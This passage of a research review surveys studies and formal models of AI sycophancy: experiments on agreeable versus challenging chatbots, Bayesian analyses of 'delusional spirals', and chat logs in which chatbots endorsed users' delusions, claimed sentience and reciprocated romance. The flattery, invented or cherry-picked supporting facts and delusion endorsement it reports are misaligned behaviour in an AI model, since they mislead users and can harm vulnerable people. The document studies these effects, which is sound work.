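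The affirming chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and the questioning one did the opposite. The affirming chatbot also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. But both chatbots had special instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, and that the instructed ones had an effect only some of the time.

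The third experiment, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to separate the effect of facts from the effect of validation. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated it or disagreed with it. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain participants' views were. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

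This complicates the idea that agreement raises certainty without evidence, because facts that support a view are evidence. But a chatbot told to agree would have looked for supporting facts whichever side the participant took. A participant who knew this could learn from those facts how good the arguments for her side are, but very little about which side is right.

### Judging oneself in the right

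In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts, beginning with 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. On average, 11 models approved of the writer's actions in 51% of these cases.

Approval from such a model is weak evidence that the user is in the right. Even if the model approved of everyone who was in the right, it would be only about twice as likely to approve of them as of people in the wrong (100% against 51%). Someone who thought she had a 50% chance of being in the right should therefore raise that to 66% at most.

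Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or disapproving model for eight rounds. Afterward, all participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The table shows the average rating after approval minus the average after disapproval.

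| Experiment | Participants | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, one reply, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, one reply, labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, eight rounds | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

(Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint contained the first and last of these experiments.)

These differences are large, but they are between an approving model and a disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. Participants also gave ratings only at the end, so we can't tell how much the approving model raised the ratings and how much the disapproving one lowered them.

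A later experiment suggests that disapproval may explain much of the earlier result. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an agreeable model with a neutral one in conflict scenarios, using 1,099 participants. After one conversation, people who had talked to the agreeable model blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and they considered that person's perspective just as much. But blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, so both results could hold.

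The rating also combines how certain participants were with how extreme their views were. Someone who gives herself a 6 instead of a 4 may be surer that she was right, or may think she was right about more of the dispute. In the imagined conflicts, a higher rating was also further from the Reddit verdict, the closest these experiments come to measuring accuracy. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated.

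The effect was smaller after eight rounds about people's own conflicts than after one reply about an imagined conflict. People probably had firmer views about their own conflicts, so the difference doesn't show that longer conversations weaken the effect.

### When an agreeable model brings people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favour. In their study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 tasks such as splitting money with a stranger, investing savings or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes, usually over four or five rounds. Some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both ran on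 GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The ordinary chatbot was already agreeable. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the chatbot with the extra instruction.

If agreement makes people more extreme, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart. The table compares talking to each chatbot with having no conversation. The figures are in standard deviations, adjusted for differences between tasks and between people.

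| Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | More agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in choices between opposite leanings | −0.21 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Gap in confidence between opposite leanings | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.12 |
| Certainty about the final choice, tasks without a right answer | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Certainty about the final choice, tasks with a right answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Size of error, tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.04 (not significant) |

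Without a conversation, the two groups' choices were about one standard deviation apart, and the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of that gap. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen.

Part of the narrowing may be noise, because three of the tasks had only two options, and any extra randomness in such choices automatically brings the groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with certainty ratings, the narrowing fell from 0.21 to 0.13, which was still significant.

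After talking with the more agreeable chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions each became surer that the best choice lay on their own side, but their choices were no further apart than those of people who had no conversation. This rise in certainty would not have shown up in a study that recorded only decisions.

Both chatbots also made people more certain of the exact choices they had made. With the ordinary chatbot, some of this added certainty was justified, because errors became smaller on tasks with a right answer. The more agreeable chatbot raised certainty about as much on these tasks but seems to have improved accuracy less. This difference in accuracy is uncertain because it was not significant (p = 0.09), and without the adjustments the more agreeable chatbot reduced errors by a significant 0.10.

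### Why the gap might narrow

Conlon and Schwardmann randomly assigned the conversation, the extra instruction and the underlying model, so the figures in the table are estimates of causal effects, but their explanation for the narrowing relies on correlations.

They propose that even a slanted chatbot passes on useful information, and that users allow for the slant. For example, if a user expects six in ten of the chatbot's points to favour her view whether or not it is true, hearing six should not change her confidence, but hearing only four should lower it.

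In line with this, choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot raised more opposing considerations or stated more facts. But what a chatbot says depends on what the user writes. Someone who already has doubts may ask about the drawbacks and then change her mind, when she would have changed it anyway. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore also rated the chatbots' replies to standard opening messages. Choices converged less on tasks where these replies were more supportive. This avoids the influence of individual users, but the tasks may differ in other ways.

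The evidence that users correct for the model's slant is also indirect. Choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less, as one would expect if experience teaches people to discount flattery. However, weekly users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have given the chatbot's answers more weight. The more agreeable chatbot affected both groups almost identically, although discounting flattery should have helped weekly users there too.

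In three studies, the content of an agreeable reply mattered more than its tone. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting considerations predicted people's choices best and flattery predicted them least. Rathje and colleagues found that facts changed certainty more than validation did, and Cheng and colleagues found that a warm style didn't significantly change how much people felt they were in the right. If a developer removed the compliments but kept the one-sided arguments, most of the effect on certainty would probably remain.

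Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks involve small sums of money, and few people have much of their identity tied to them. The researchers accept that agreement might have stronger effects in politics or personal conflicts. When measured by certainty ratings instead of two-option choices, the gap narrowed by 0.07 standard deviations on moral tasks, which was not significant, and by a significant 0.16 on other tasks. The difference between these two figures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). Even the moral tasks are a poor guide to personal conflicts, because deciding how much of $3 to share is very different from deciding whether to apologise to a sister.

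### Certainty measured more than once

Cheng and colleagues measured confidence only at the end, and so did Conlon and Schwardmann. Random assignment lets them compare groups, but neither study can show how any one person's confidence changed. Rathje and colleagues measured certainty before and after the conversation, as did Naveed and Fain (2026) in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*.

Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and stricter moderation of social media with GPT-5.4-mini. Discussions could last up to seven rounds and averaged 3.4. The model had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to agree gently or to agree strongly, or it had none of these instructions.

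Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between the four versions. There was no group without a discussion, so the rise may come from thinking about the topic or from answering the same question twice. The versions did seem to differ in how often confidence fell:

| Instructions | Confidence fell | Opinion moved away from neutral |
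|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 13.9% | 19.0% |
| None | 3.6% | 28.3% |
| Agree gently | 7.0% | 28.0% |
| Agree strongly | 9.7% | 26.4% |

Confidence fell significantly more often with the accuracy-first version than with the ordinary one, but the overall difference among the four versions was not quite significant after a correction for testing several outcomes (p = 0.056). Adding agreement to the ordinary model had no visible effect on certainty, but with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

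In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks and rated their certainty after each one. The dilemmas involved questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do some harm.

Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. People with the agreeable model were more certain than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. They didn't rate themselves more favourably than the average person, unlike the participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments.

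This is good evidence that three weeks of agreement doesn't make people surer in general. It is weaker evidence about certainty in a single belief, because each session was a new chat on a topic the participant chose from a list of 16. The finding may not apply to someone who returns to the same grievance every evening with a model that remembers the earlier conversations.

None of these studies measured certainty during a conversation, so they can't show whether it rises a little with each agreeable reply or jumps after the first and then levels off.

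### Whether users notice agreement

People can tell when a model is agreeing with them. At the end of the three-week trial, participants rated how much their AI had validated and challenged them, and their ratings matched the version they had used.

People can notice that a chatbot agrees with them without seeing it as biased. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw affirming chatbots as unbiased and questioning ones as highly biased. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants often described approving models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This makes sense because someone who thinks she is right expects a fair judge to agree with her.

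Scepticism about AI didn't protect people much from the effect of an agreeable reply. When Cheng and colleagues labelled the same replies as coming from a human or an AI, participants trusted the AI less, but approval made them surer that they were in the right about as much under either label. Recognising flattery may not protect people either. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) cites older research in which praise from a computer pleased people who knew it was insincere.

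These findings are hard to reconcile with Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that users correct for a chatbot's slant. Both could be true if people discount agreement without being able to say so, or if they discount it when deciding about money but not when judging themselves. Researchers could test this by asking users how often they expect a model to agree with people who are wrong, then measuring how much its agreement changes their certainty.

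### Whether users prefer agreement

People prefer agreeable models to models that challenge them. In Cheng and colleagues' eight-round conversations, participants were 13% more willing to return to the approving model than to the disapproving one, and they trusted it more. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than people who chose another model to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

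Naveed and Fain found a similar preference, though the version people preferred was less accurate on a separate set of factual questions. When messages repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to these questions, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly agreeable version 9%. But people who discussed policy with the accuracy-first version rated it lower on five-point scales than others rated the ordinary one, with average satisfaction of 3.76 compared with 4.41 and average trust of 3.73 compared with 4.26. Because the accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks, they don't show that people prefer wrong answers. People may have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement.

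However, making a model more agreeable than usual doesn't seem to make users like it more. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary version and the two agreeable ones. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more agreeable chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, but by under 0.1 points on five-point scales. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred agreement, which still fits this pattern because the researchers had removed validating language from the neutral model, probably making it less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot.

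Cheng and colleagues worry that users' approval gives developers an incentive to make models ever more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for such a trend by sending their opening messages to 102 other models, including several released in 2026. Every model raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but the share of supporting considerations had not risen significantly since 2024.

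## Why certainty can grow without new evidence

Formal models can show what would have to be true for a user's certainty to keep rising over a long conversation. In the simplest model, each party becomes more certain because the other seems certain. In two more detailed models from 2026, the user reasons correctly from each message but is wrong about how the chatbot chose it.

### Two parties that borrow each other's certainty

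Suppose the evidence about the driver's rattle supports a probability of only 50%, or log-odds of 0. Any log-odds above that are excess. In this invented illustration, each party keeps a share s of its own excess from one round to the next, because some of it fades as doubts return, and adds k times the other party's excess:

driver's new excess = s × driver's excess + k × model's excess

model's new excess = s × model's excess + k × driver's excess

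Adding the two lines shows that the total excess is multiplied by s + k each round, so it shrinks toward zero if s + k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the table, s is 0.7. The driver starts with an excess of 1 (a confidence of 73%), and the model starts with none.

| Round | Driver, k = 0.2 | Model, k = 0.2 | Driver, k = 0.4 | Model, k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73% | 50% | 73% | 50% |
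| 1 | 67% | 55% | 67% | 60% |
| 2 | 63% | 57% | 66% | 64% |
| 5 | 58% | 57% | 69% | 69% |
| 10 | 54% | 54% | 79% | 79% |
| 20 | 52% | 52% | 97% | 97% |

With k at 0.2 the total shrinks by a tenth each round, and with k at 0.4 it grows by a tenth. But the driver's confidence falls at first in both cases, and even with k at 0.4 it doesn't get back to 73% until the eighth round. An experiment that stopped after three or four rounds and measured only the user's confidence would show her becoming less sure, even if the pair were on its way to 97%.

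The excess grows because each party treats the other's certainty as independent evidence, when part of it came from that party in the first place. (Models can learn to discount such repeats, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, found in training experiments.)

The two parties needn't influence each other equally. If both keep 70% of their excess, growth requires the product of the two k values to exceed 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If either value is zero, nothing grows, so a loop needs influence in both directions. In Tran's main model, a user's agreement had no more effect than a request to repeat the answer, which suggests that the user's influence on the model was close to zero. If that influence were 0.05, the total would grow only if the driver added more than 1.8 times the model's excess to her own in each round. With a model like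 that one, confidence seems unlikely to keep growing through exchange alone, although nobody has measured s or k in a real conversation.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, find a similar threshold in a model that tracks only the user's log-odds, H. (They are a different team from the Ghosh and colleagues who compared confidence readings in small Qwen models.) They multiply the strength of the chatbot's echo by the user's liking for flattery to get a single feedback strength, a. In the symmetric case, belief changes at the rate

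dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

where r is the rate at which the user would switch between the two views on her own. Close to zero, sinh H is almost equal to H, so a small lean fades if a is below 2r and grows if a is above it. Further out, sinh H rises much faster than H, so the growth eventually stops. With r at 0.5 and a at 2, which is twice the threshold, belief settles at about 90% or 10%.

In this model, correcting a false belief takes stronger evidence than preventing one. Any steady stream of true evidence moves an undecided user toward the truth. At the same settings, a user who is 90% sure of a falsehood keeps believing it unless the evidence pushes her log-odds down by more than about 0.9 per unit of time. These settings don't come from data, whereas Mehta and colleagues fitted a two-way model to real chat logs.

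### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

Borrowing certainty like this is a mistake in reasoning. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Batista and Griffiths, shows that certainty can also grow without that mistake. The user they describe applies Bayes' rule correctly to every example the chatbot gives her. Her only error is to think that the examples come from the world, when the chatbot drew them from the hypothesis she just stated.

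Suppose the driver thinks there is a 60% chance that the heat shield is causing the rattle and a 40% chance that a loose exhaust clamp is. She names one fault to the chatbot, choosing each with the probability she assigns it, and asks what such rattles are like. The chatbot replies with a detail from cases of that fault. "Shield-like" details turn up in 80% of shield cases and 20% of clamp cases. The driver takes the detail as a report on cars like hers.

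The chance that she hears a shield-like detail is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%. If she does, her confidence in the shield rises to 86%, and otherwise it falls to 27%. Her average confidence in the shield is 0.56 × 86% + 0.44 × 27%, which is still 60%. But her confidence in whichever fault now seems likelier rises from 60% to an average of 80%, because when her confidence in the shield falls to 27%, her confidence in the clamp rises to 73%.

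Her accuracy falls as her certainty grows. The chatbot never looked at the car, so 56% of drivers end up favouring the shield and 44% the clamp, regardless of the actual fault. If the shield is loose in 60% of such cars, the favoured answer is now right 51% of the time, down from 60%.

The general proof is short. Write d₀ for the user's original evidence and d for the new example. Averaged over the hypotheses she might state, the chatbot's example has exactly the distribution she expects:

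p(d | d₀) = Σ p(d | h) × p(h | d₀)

If examples appear as often as a user expects, they don't change her belief on average, so the average probability that a population of such users gives each hypothesis stays the same. Each user still becomes more certain, because every example shifts her belief one way or the other. In a long enough conversation, 60% of drivers become certain of the shield and 40% become certain of the clamp. An unbiased chatbot that drew its examples from the world would lead nearly all of them to the truth.

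The average probability these users assign to a fixed claim doesn't drift, but their confidence in the leading answer rises while their accuracy falls. A study that tested for escalation only by checking for drift would miss this.

The result about averages depends on how the user picks the hypothesis she states. If a driver always names the fault she thinks is more likely, she says "heat shield" every time, and her average confidence in it rises from 60% to 74% after one example. Real users probably choose more like this, in which case their average confidence would drift too.

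### A test with a number rule

Batista and Griffiths tested the theory on 557 people with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people think of something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the true rule.

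The experimenters varied how the model chose its sequences. For someone who had guessed "increases by two", a confirming model might give 8-10-12, and a disconfirming model might give 2-8-14. In the random version, the sequences came from a fixed list of even numbers, regardless of the guess. The default model had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| Source of the sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
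|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to disconfirm the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who got random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the default model. They also lost most of their confidence, which was reasonable because about 70% of them were still wrong. Their average rating fell by 56.8 points, so it must have been at least 57 at the start. If the default group started at a similar level, its average rating ended above 60, even though 94% of its members were wrong.

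Someone who thinks the sequences are drawn at random has good reason to become more certain. If the rule allowed any even numbers, a random draw would be very unlikely to produce 8-10-12. The sequence is therefore evidence against that broader rule, unless someone chose it to match the guess.

A fifth version of the model praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about sequences. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, so the added praise did not lower the success rate below that of the default model. This fits other experiments, which found that the content of an agreeable reply matters more than its tone.

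The statistical results are more mixed than the table suggests. The planned comparison between confirming and disconfirming sequences showed a significant difference in confidence, but not in whether people found the rule (p = 0.143). The contrast between the default model and random sequences came from an exploratory analysis. The default group's rise of 5.4 points was significant but small, and some of it could come from ordinary reflection, since no group did the puzzle without an AI.

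More people also dropped out of the random group, perhaps because unpredictable sequences frustrated them. Final ratings were missing for 16.1% of that group and 1.8% of the confirming group. This difference can't explain the main results. Even if everyone who left the random group had kept the same confidence throughout, the group's confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points on average. And if a fifth of the group had left without finding the rule, its success rate would still have been about 24%.

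The bigger doubt is that the puzzle may not resemble ordinary use. The chatbot in this task can only give examples, and the user can't check them against anything else. In a conversation about a car or a tax bill, even a flattering model might mention a fact that rules out the user's guess.

### A chatbot that chooses what to report

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, allow for such facts. A user is unsure which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

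1. The user states one of the claims, picking each as often as she believes it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each one points to the true claim with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports a fact. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the claim the user has just stated, making it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
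4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The first kind of user, whom Chandra and colleagues call naive, assumes that π is zero. To her, a report in favour of a claim is 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so each one multiplies her odds by 1.5. If she starts at 50%, or even odds, eleven such reports bring her to 1.5¹¹ ≈ 86 to 1, or 98.9%, and a twelfth brings her to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%. A lead of twelve reports on one side is therefore enough to take her past 99%, even if every one of them is invented.

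Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false claim. The chatbot has no plan to bring this about. It only supports whatever she says in each round, and she says what she believes. If her probability for the false claim is p, the share of reports that support it is

πp + (1 − π) × 2/5

When the sycophancy rate π is 50% and the user is undecided, each report has a 45% chance of supporting the falsehood, so the reports still favour the truth slightly. A single misleading report is enough to raise her confidence in the falsehood, p, to 60%, where reports are equally likely to support either side. Above 60%, they are more likely to support the falsehood. If the sycophancy rate is below one in six, there is no such tipping point, because reports remain more likely to support the truth however sure she is of the falsehood.

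One can use these rules to calculate the chance that a naive user ever reaches 99% confidence in the false claim if the conversation never ends. The "factual" chatbot in the last column never invents anything. When it is sycophantic, it picks whichever of its two true facts best supports the user's view.

| Sycophancy rate (π) | Chatbot that may invent facts | Factual chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
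| 10% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 31% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points. Each conversation stopped after 100 rounds, so their spiral rates should be no higher than these, apart from sampling noise. They found the same pattern. Spirals were rare with an impartial chatbot, significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of only 10%, and reached 50% when the chatbot was always sycophantic. An always sycophantic chatbot's reports contain no information about the world, and the user tends to settle on whichever claim they happened to favour early on.

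Invented facts unrelated to the user's opinion also did harm, but less than flattery did. If half the chatbot's reports are random inventions, the same calculation gives a 9% chance of a spiral, compared with 31% if half are flattery. Flattery does more harm because, unlike random errors, it follows the user's belief and so creates a feedback loop.

It is hard to say which row describes a real model. Chandra and colleagues put the rate of sycophancy at 50% to 70%, based on 2025 tests by Fanous and colleagues. The tests showed sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but Batista and Griffiths note that models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. The lower figure may be the closer match, because "sycophantic" in the simulation means having no regard for the truth. That figure is just below the one-in-six rate at which the tipping point appears.

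### When the chatbot may only tell the truth

A flattering chatbot that states only facts can mislead a user only by choosing which facts to report. When she states the false claim, it can support her if at least one of its two facts does, which happens 64% of the time. When she states the true claim, it has to report a misleading fact only if both facts are misleading, which happens 16% of the time. An undecided user is equally likely to state either claim, so she gets a misleading fact 40% of the time, the same as from an impartial chatbot. The flattering chatbot therefore does her no harm on average, and begins to mislead her only when she leans toward the falsehood.

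Chandra and colleagues found that restricting the chatbot to true facts made spirals less common but didn't eliminate them, and sycophancy still had a significant effect at a rate of 10%. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the chatbot having only two facts to choose from. With ten, at least one would support the false claim 99% of the time, so the factual chatbot could support it almost as often as one that invents facts. A model that can search the web can find far more than ten facts on most disputed questions. Chandra and colleagues report that their qualitative results don't depend much on their settings, but the number of facts probably has a large effect on how often a factual chatbot causes spirals.

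### A user who expects flattery

The second kind of user knows how the chatbot works but not how often it flatters. At first she treats every value of π from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After each reply, she updates both her belief about the claim and her estimate of π.

Her reasoning is easiest to follow if she knows the rate, say 50%. The chatbot then supports the claim she states 80% of the time if it is true and 70% of the time if it is false. Agreement multiplies her odds by only 80/70, or about 1.14, instead of 1.5. Disagreement still divides them by 1.5, because a sycophantic reply would never contradict her. One contradiction therefore cancels about three agreements. She needs 35 agreeing replies in a row to pass 99% confidence, while the naive user needs 12.

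A user who doesn't know how often a chatbot simply agrees with her can estimate it from how its replies change when her opinion does. If the chatbot supports "dangerous" in one round and "safe" in the next, each time just after she has said so, she can tell that it is following her. This gets harder as she becomes more certain, because if she makes the same claim every time, she never sees how the chatbot would have answered the opposite one.

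Spirals were much rarer for these informed users at every sycophancy rate in the simulations. A chatbot that could invent facts still produced significantly more spirals than an impartial one at rates between 10% and 50%. Spirals became less common again from 60% upward, because flattery that frequent is easy to detect. The factual chatbot produced significantly more spirals than the impartial one at rates of 20% and above, and it was more effective against informed users than the chatbot that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selected truths leave fewer statistical traces than invented facts.

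In one paper's simulations, even an ideal reasoner who knows about sycophancy remains vulnerable to it, but probability theory strictly limits how vulnerable she can be.

### A limit of 1 in 99

Imagine 200 users who each start out 50% sure of a claim that is true for 100 of them and false for the other 100. All of them have correct assumptions about the chatbot, so they are calibrated, and at least 99% of those who ever become 99% sure of the claim are right. That allows at most one wrong user for every 99 right ones. Since at most 100 users can be right, on average no more than 100/99 of the other 100 ever become 99% sure of the falsehood. Each of those 100 users therefore has at most a 1/99 chance of a spiral, or about 1.01%, however long the conversation lasts.

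The same limit follows from her odds on a false claim, which start at 1. Each message multiplies those odds by its probability if the claim were true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Because the claim is false, this factor averages at most 1 over the messages she could receive, so her expected odds never rise above 1. If she reaches odds of 99 with probability q, and we stop updating her odds there, her expected odds are at least 99q, so q is at most 1/99.

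The universal bound on misleading evidence limits the chance that evidence will strongly favor a false claim. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves a version that holds no matter when the observer stops collecting evidence. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) applies the bound to how often repeated looks at trial data can suggest that a useless drug works. The limit is proportional to the starting odds, so a user who starts out 80% confident in a false claim and weighs the evidence correctly has at most a 4/99 chance, or about 4%, of reaching 99% confidence.

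The bound has two conditions, which *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) states in general form. If a quantity besides the claim is unknown, as the sycophancy rate is here, the bound holds only on average over the user's prior for that quantity. If the user's model of the situation is wrong, the bound doesn't hold at all.

The second condition explains the high rates for naive users, who assume the chatbot is impartial. When it is always sycophantic, they can spiral half the time, about fifty times the limit. When it is impartial, their assumption is correct, and their 0.8% chance of spiraling is within the limit.

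The first condition is consistent with the pattern that Chandra and colleagues found for informed users. These users can have more than a 1.01% chance of a spiral at some sycophancy rates if their chance is lower at others, because only the average over all rates has to stay below 1.01%. Sycophancy can therefore add very little to the average informed user's risk, since she would have a 0.8% chance of a spiral even with a chatbot she knew to be impartial.

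The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" needs some qualification. The naive user calculates correctly but starts from a false assumption about the chatbot, which causes nearly all of the damage. The informed user is fully ideal, and when she is 99% confident, she is wrong at most 1% of the time. Chandra and colleagues compare her to a judge who knows that a prosecutor is selecting the evidence but still convicts more people as a result. The comparison is fair, but the share of those convicted who are innocent depends on the standard of proof. It can be as high as half if the judge convicts at 50% confidence, but no more than one in a hundred at 99%.

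The limit is less comforting for a whole population because it averages over all the chatbots a user thinks she might have, while millions of people use the same one. If spirals are common at that chatbot's sycophancy rate, their rarity at other rates doesn't reduce those users' risk. Over any fifth of the range of sycophancy rates, say from 20% to 40%, an informed user's average chance of a spiral could in principle be as high as 5/99, or about 5%. Chandra and colleagues also point out that a small increase affects many people when a product has a billion users.

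### Whether real users allow for flattery

The theories therefore depend on what people assume about the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users adjust for a chatbot's slant. In their simple model, the amount of sycophancy affects how far apart people's choices end up only if it is stronger than users expect.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment fits the informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model better than the naive one. In that model, a chatbot with a sycophancy rate of 50% should push naive users with opposite leanings further apart within a few rounds, since five agreeing replies in a row are enough to raise someone's confidence from 50% to 88%. In the experiment, the estimated gap in choices narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks and widened by a nearly significant amount in only one, which asked what people would pay for coffee. Most of that narrowing disappeared with the extra-agreeable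 chatbot, which flattered more than people were used to, but choices still did not move significantly further apart than with no chat.

In the number puzzle, by contrast, people behaved like naive users. They may have had no reason to suspect the examples, because the instructions presented the task as a game in which an AI would help them discover a rule. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to invest her savings and tells it which way she is leaning has more reason to expect a slanted answer. This explanation is only a guess, since neither study asked participants how they thought the AI chose what to say.

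Users may also learn about a chatbot's flattery too late. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who developed delusions over long conversations and eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, but kept spiralling. When the informed user in the simulations raises her estimate of the sycophancy rate, she also discounts every earlier reply. To do the same, a person would have to remember which of her reasons came from the chatbot and what she had said just before each one. If she discounts only the next reply, she keeps the certainty she built up from the previous hundred.

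## Evidence of a two-way loop in real chat logs

The closest study of such loops outside the laboratory is Mehta and colleagues' analysis of chat logs donated by 19 people. They found that each party was more likely to endorse a delusion soon after the other had endorsed one, and that the chatbot's own earlier endorsements had the largest effect over time. A two-way loop would produce this pattern, but the order of messages can't prove that there was one. Endorsing a delusion is also only a rough sign of how confident someone is in it.

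### What the logs contain

The participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and through media contacts. A language model labelled each of the 390,447 messages in their chat logs for whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning it expressed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. Fiction, hypotheticals and jokes did not count. Users endorsed delusions in 15.3% of their messages, and chatbots did so in 28.6% of theirs.

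*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same people, describes their conversations in more detail. About half the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved discussions of AI sentience. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas. One user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one new chat after another, and the chatbot replied, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding."

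Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, but their definition includes summarising what the user has said, which good listeners also do. Their findings on romance are more specific. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either party. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

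All 19 people had come to harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. The study had no comparison group of users who discussed similar ideas without coming to harm. The logs can therefore show how these conversations developed, but not how often ordinary conversations develop the same way.

### Separating the four influence paths

Mehta and colleagues wrote one equation for each party. The equations predict the log-odds that the party's next message will endorse a delusion:

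log-odds(user endorses) = α_user + β_MU × z_MU + β_UU × z_UU

log-odds(model endorses) = α_model + β_UM × z_UM + β_MM × z_MM

U stands for the user and M for the model, with the source of the influence first, so MU is the path from model to user. Each α is a baseline, each β is the strength of a path, and each z is the influence that has built up along that path. Before each message by the party on the receiving end, the influence changes as follows:

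new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

Here u is the number of endorsements the source has made since the receiver's previous message. Each path has its own decay rate λ and a half-life of 0.693/λ, measured in the receiver's messages. Every z resets to zero when a new chat begins.

The table shows how much one endorsement of a delusion adds to the log-odds of an endorsement in each of the receiver's next three messages. The last column gives the total over all later messages, which is β/(e^λ − 1) because the effect shrinks by the same factor with each message.

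| Path | β | Half-life | Next | Second | Third | All later messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to model | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.26 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 1.6 |
| Model to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
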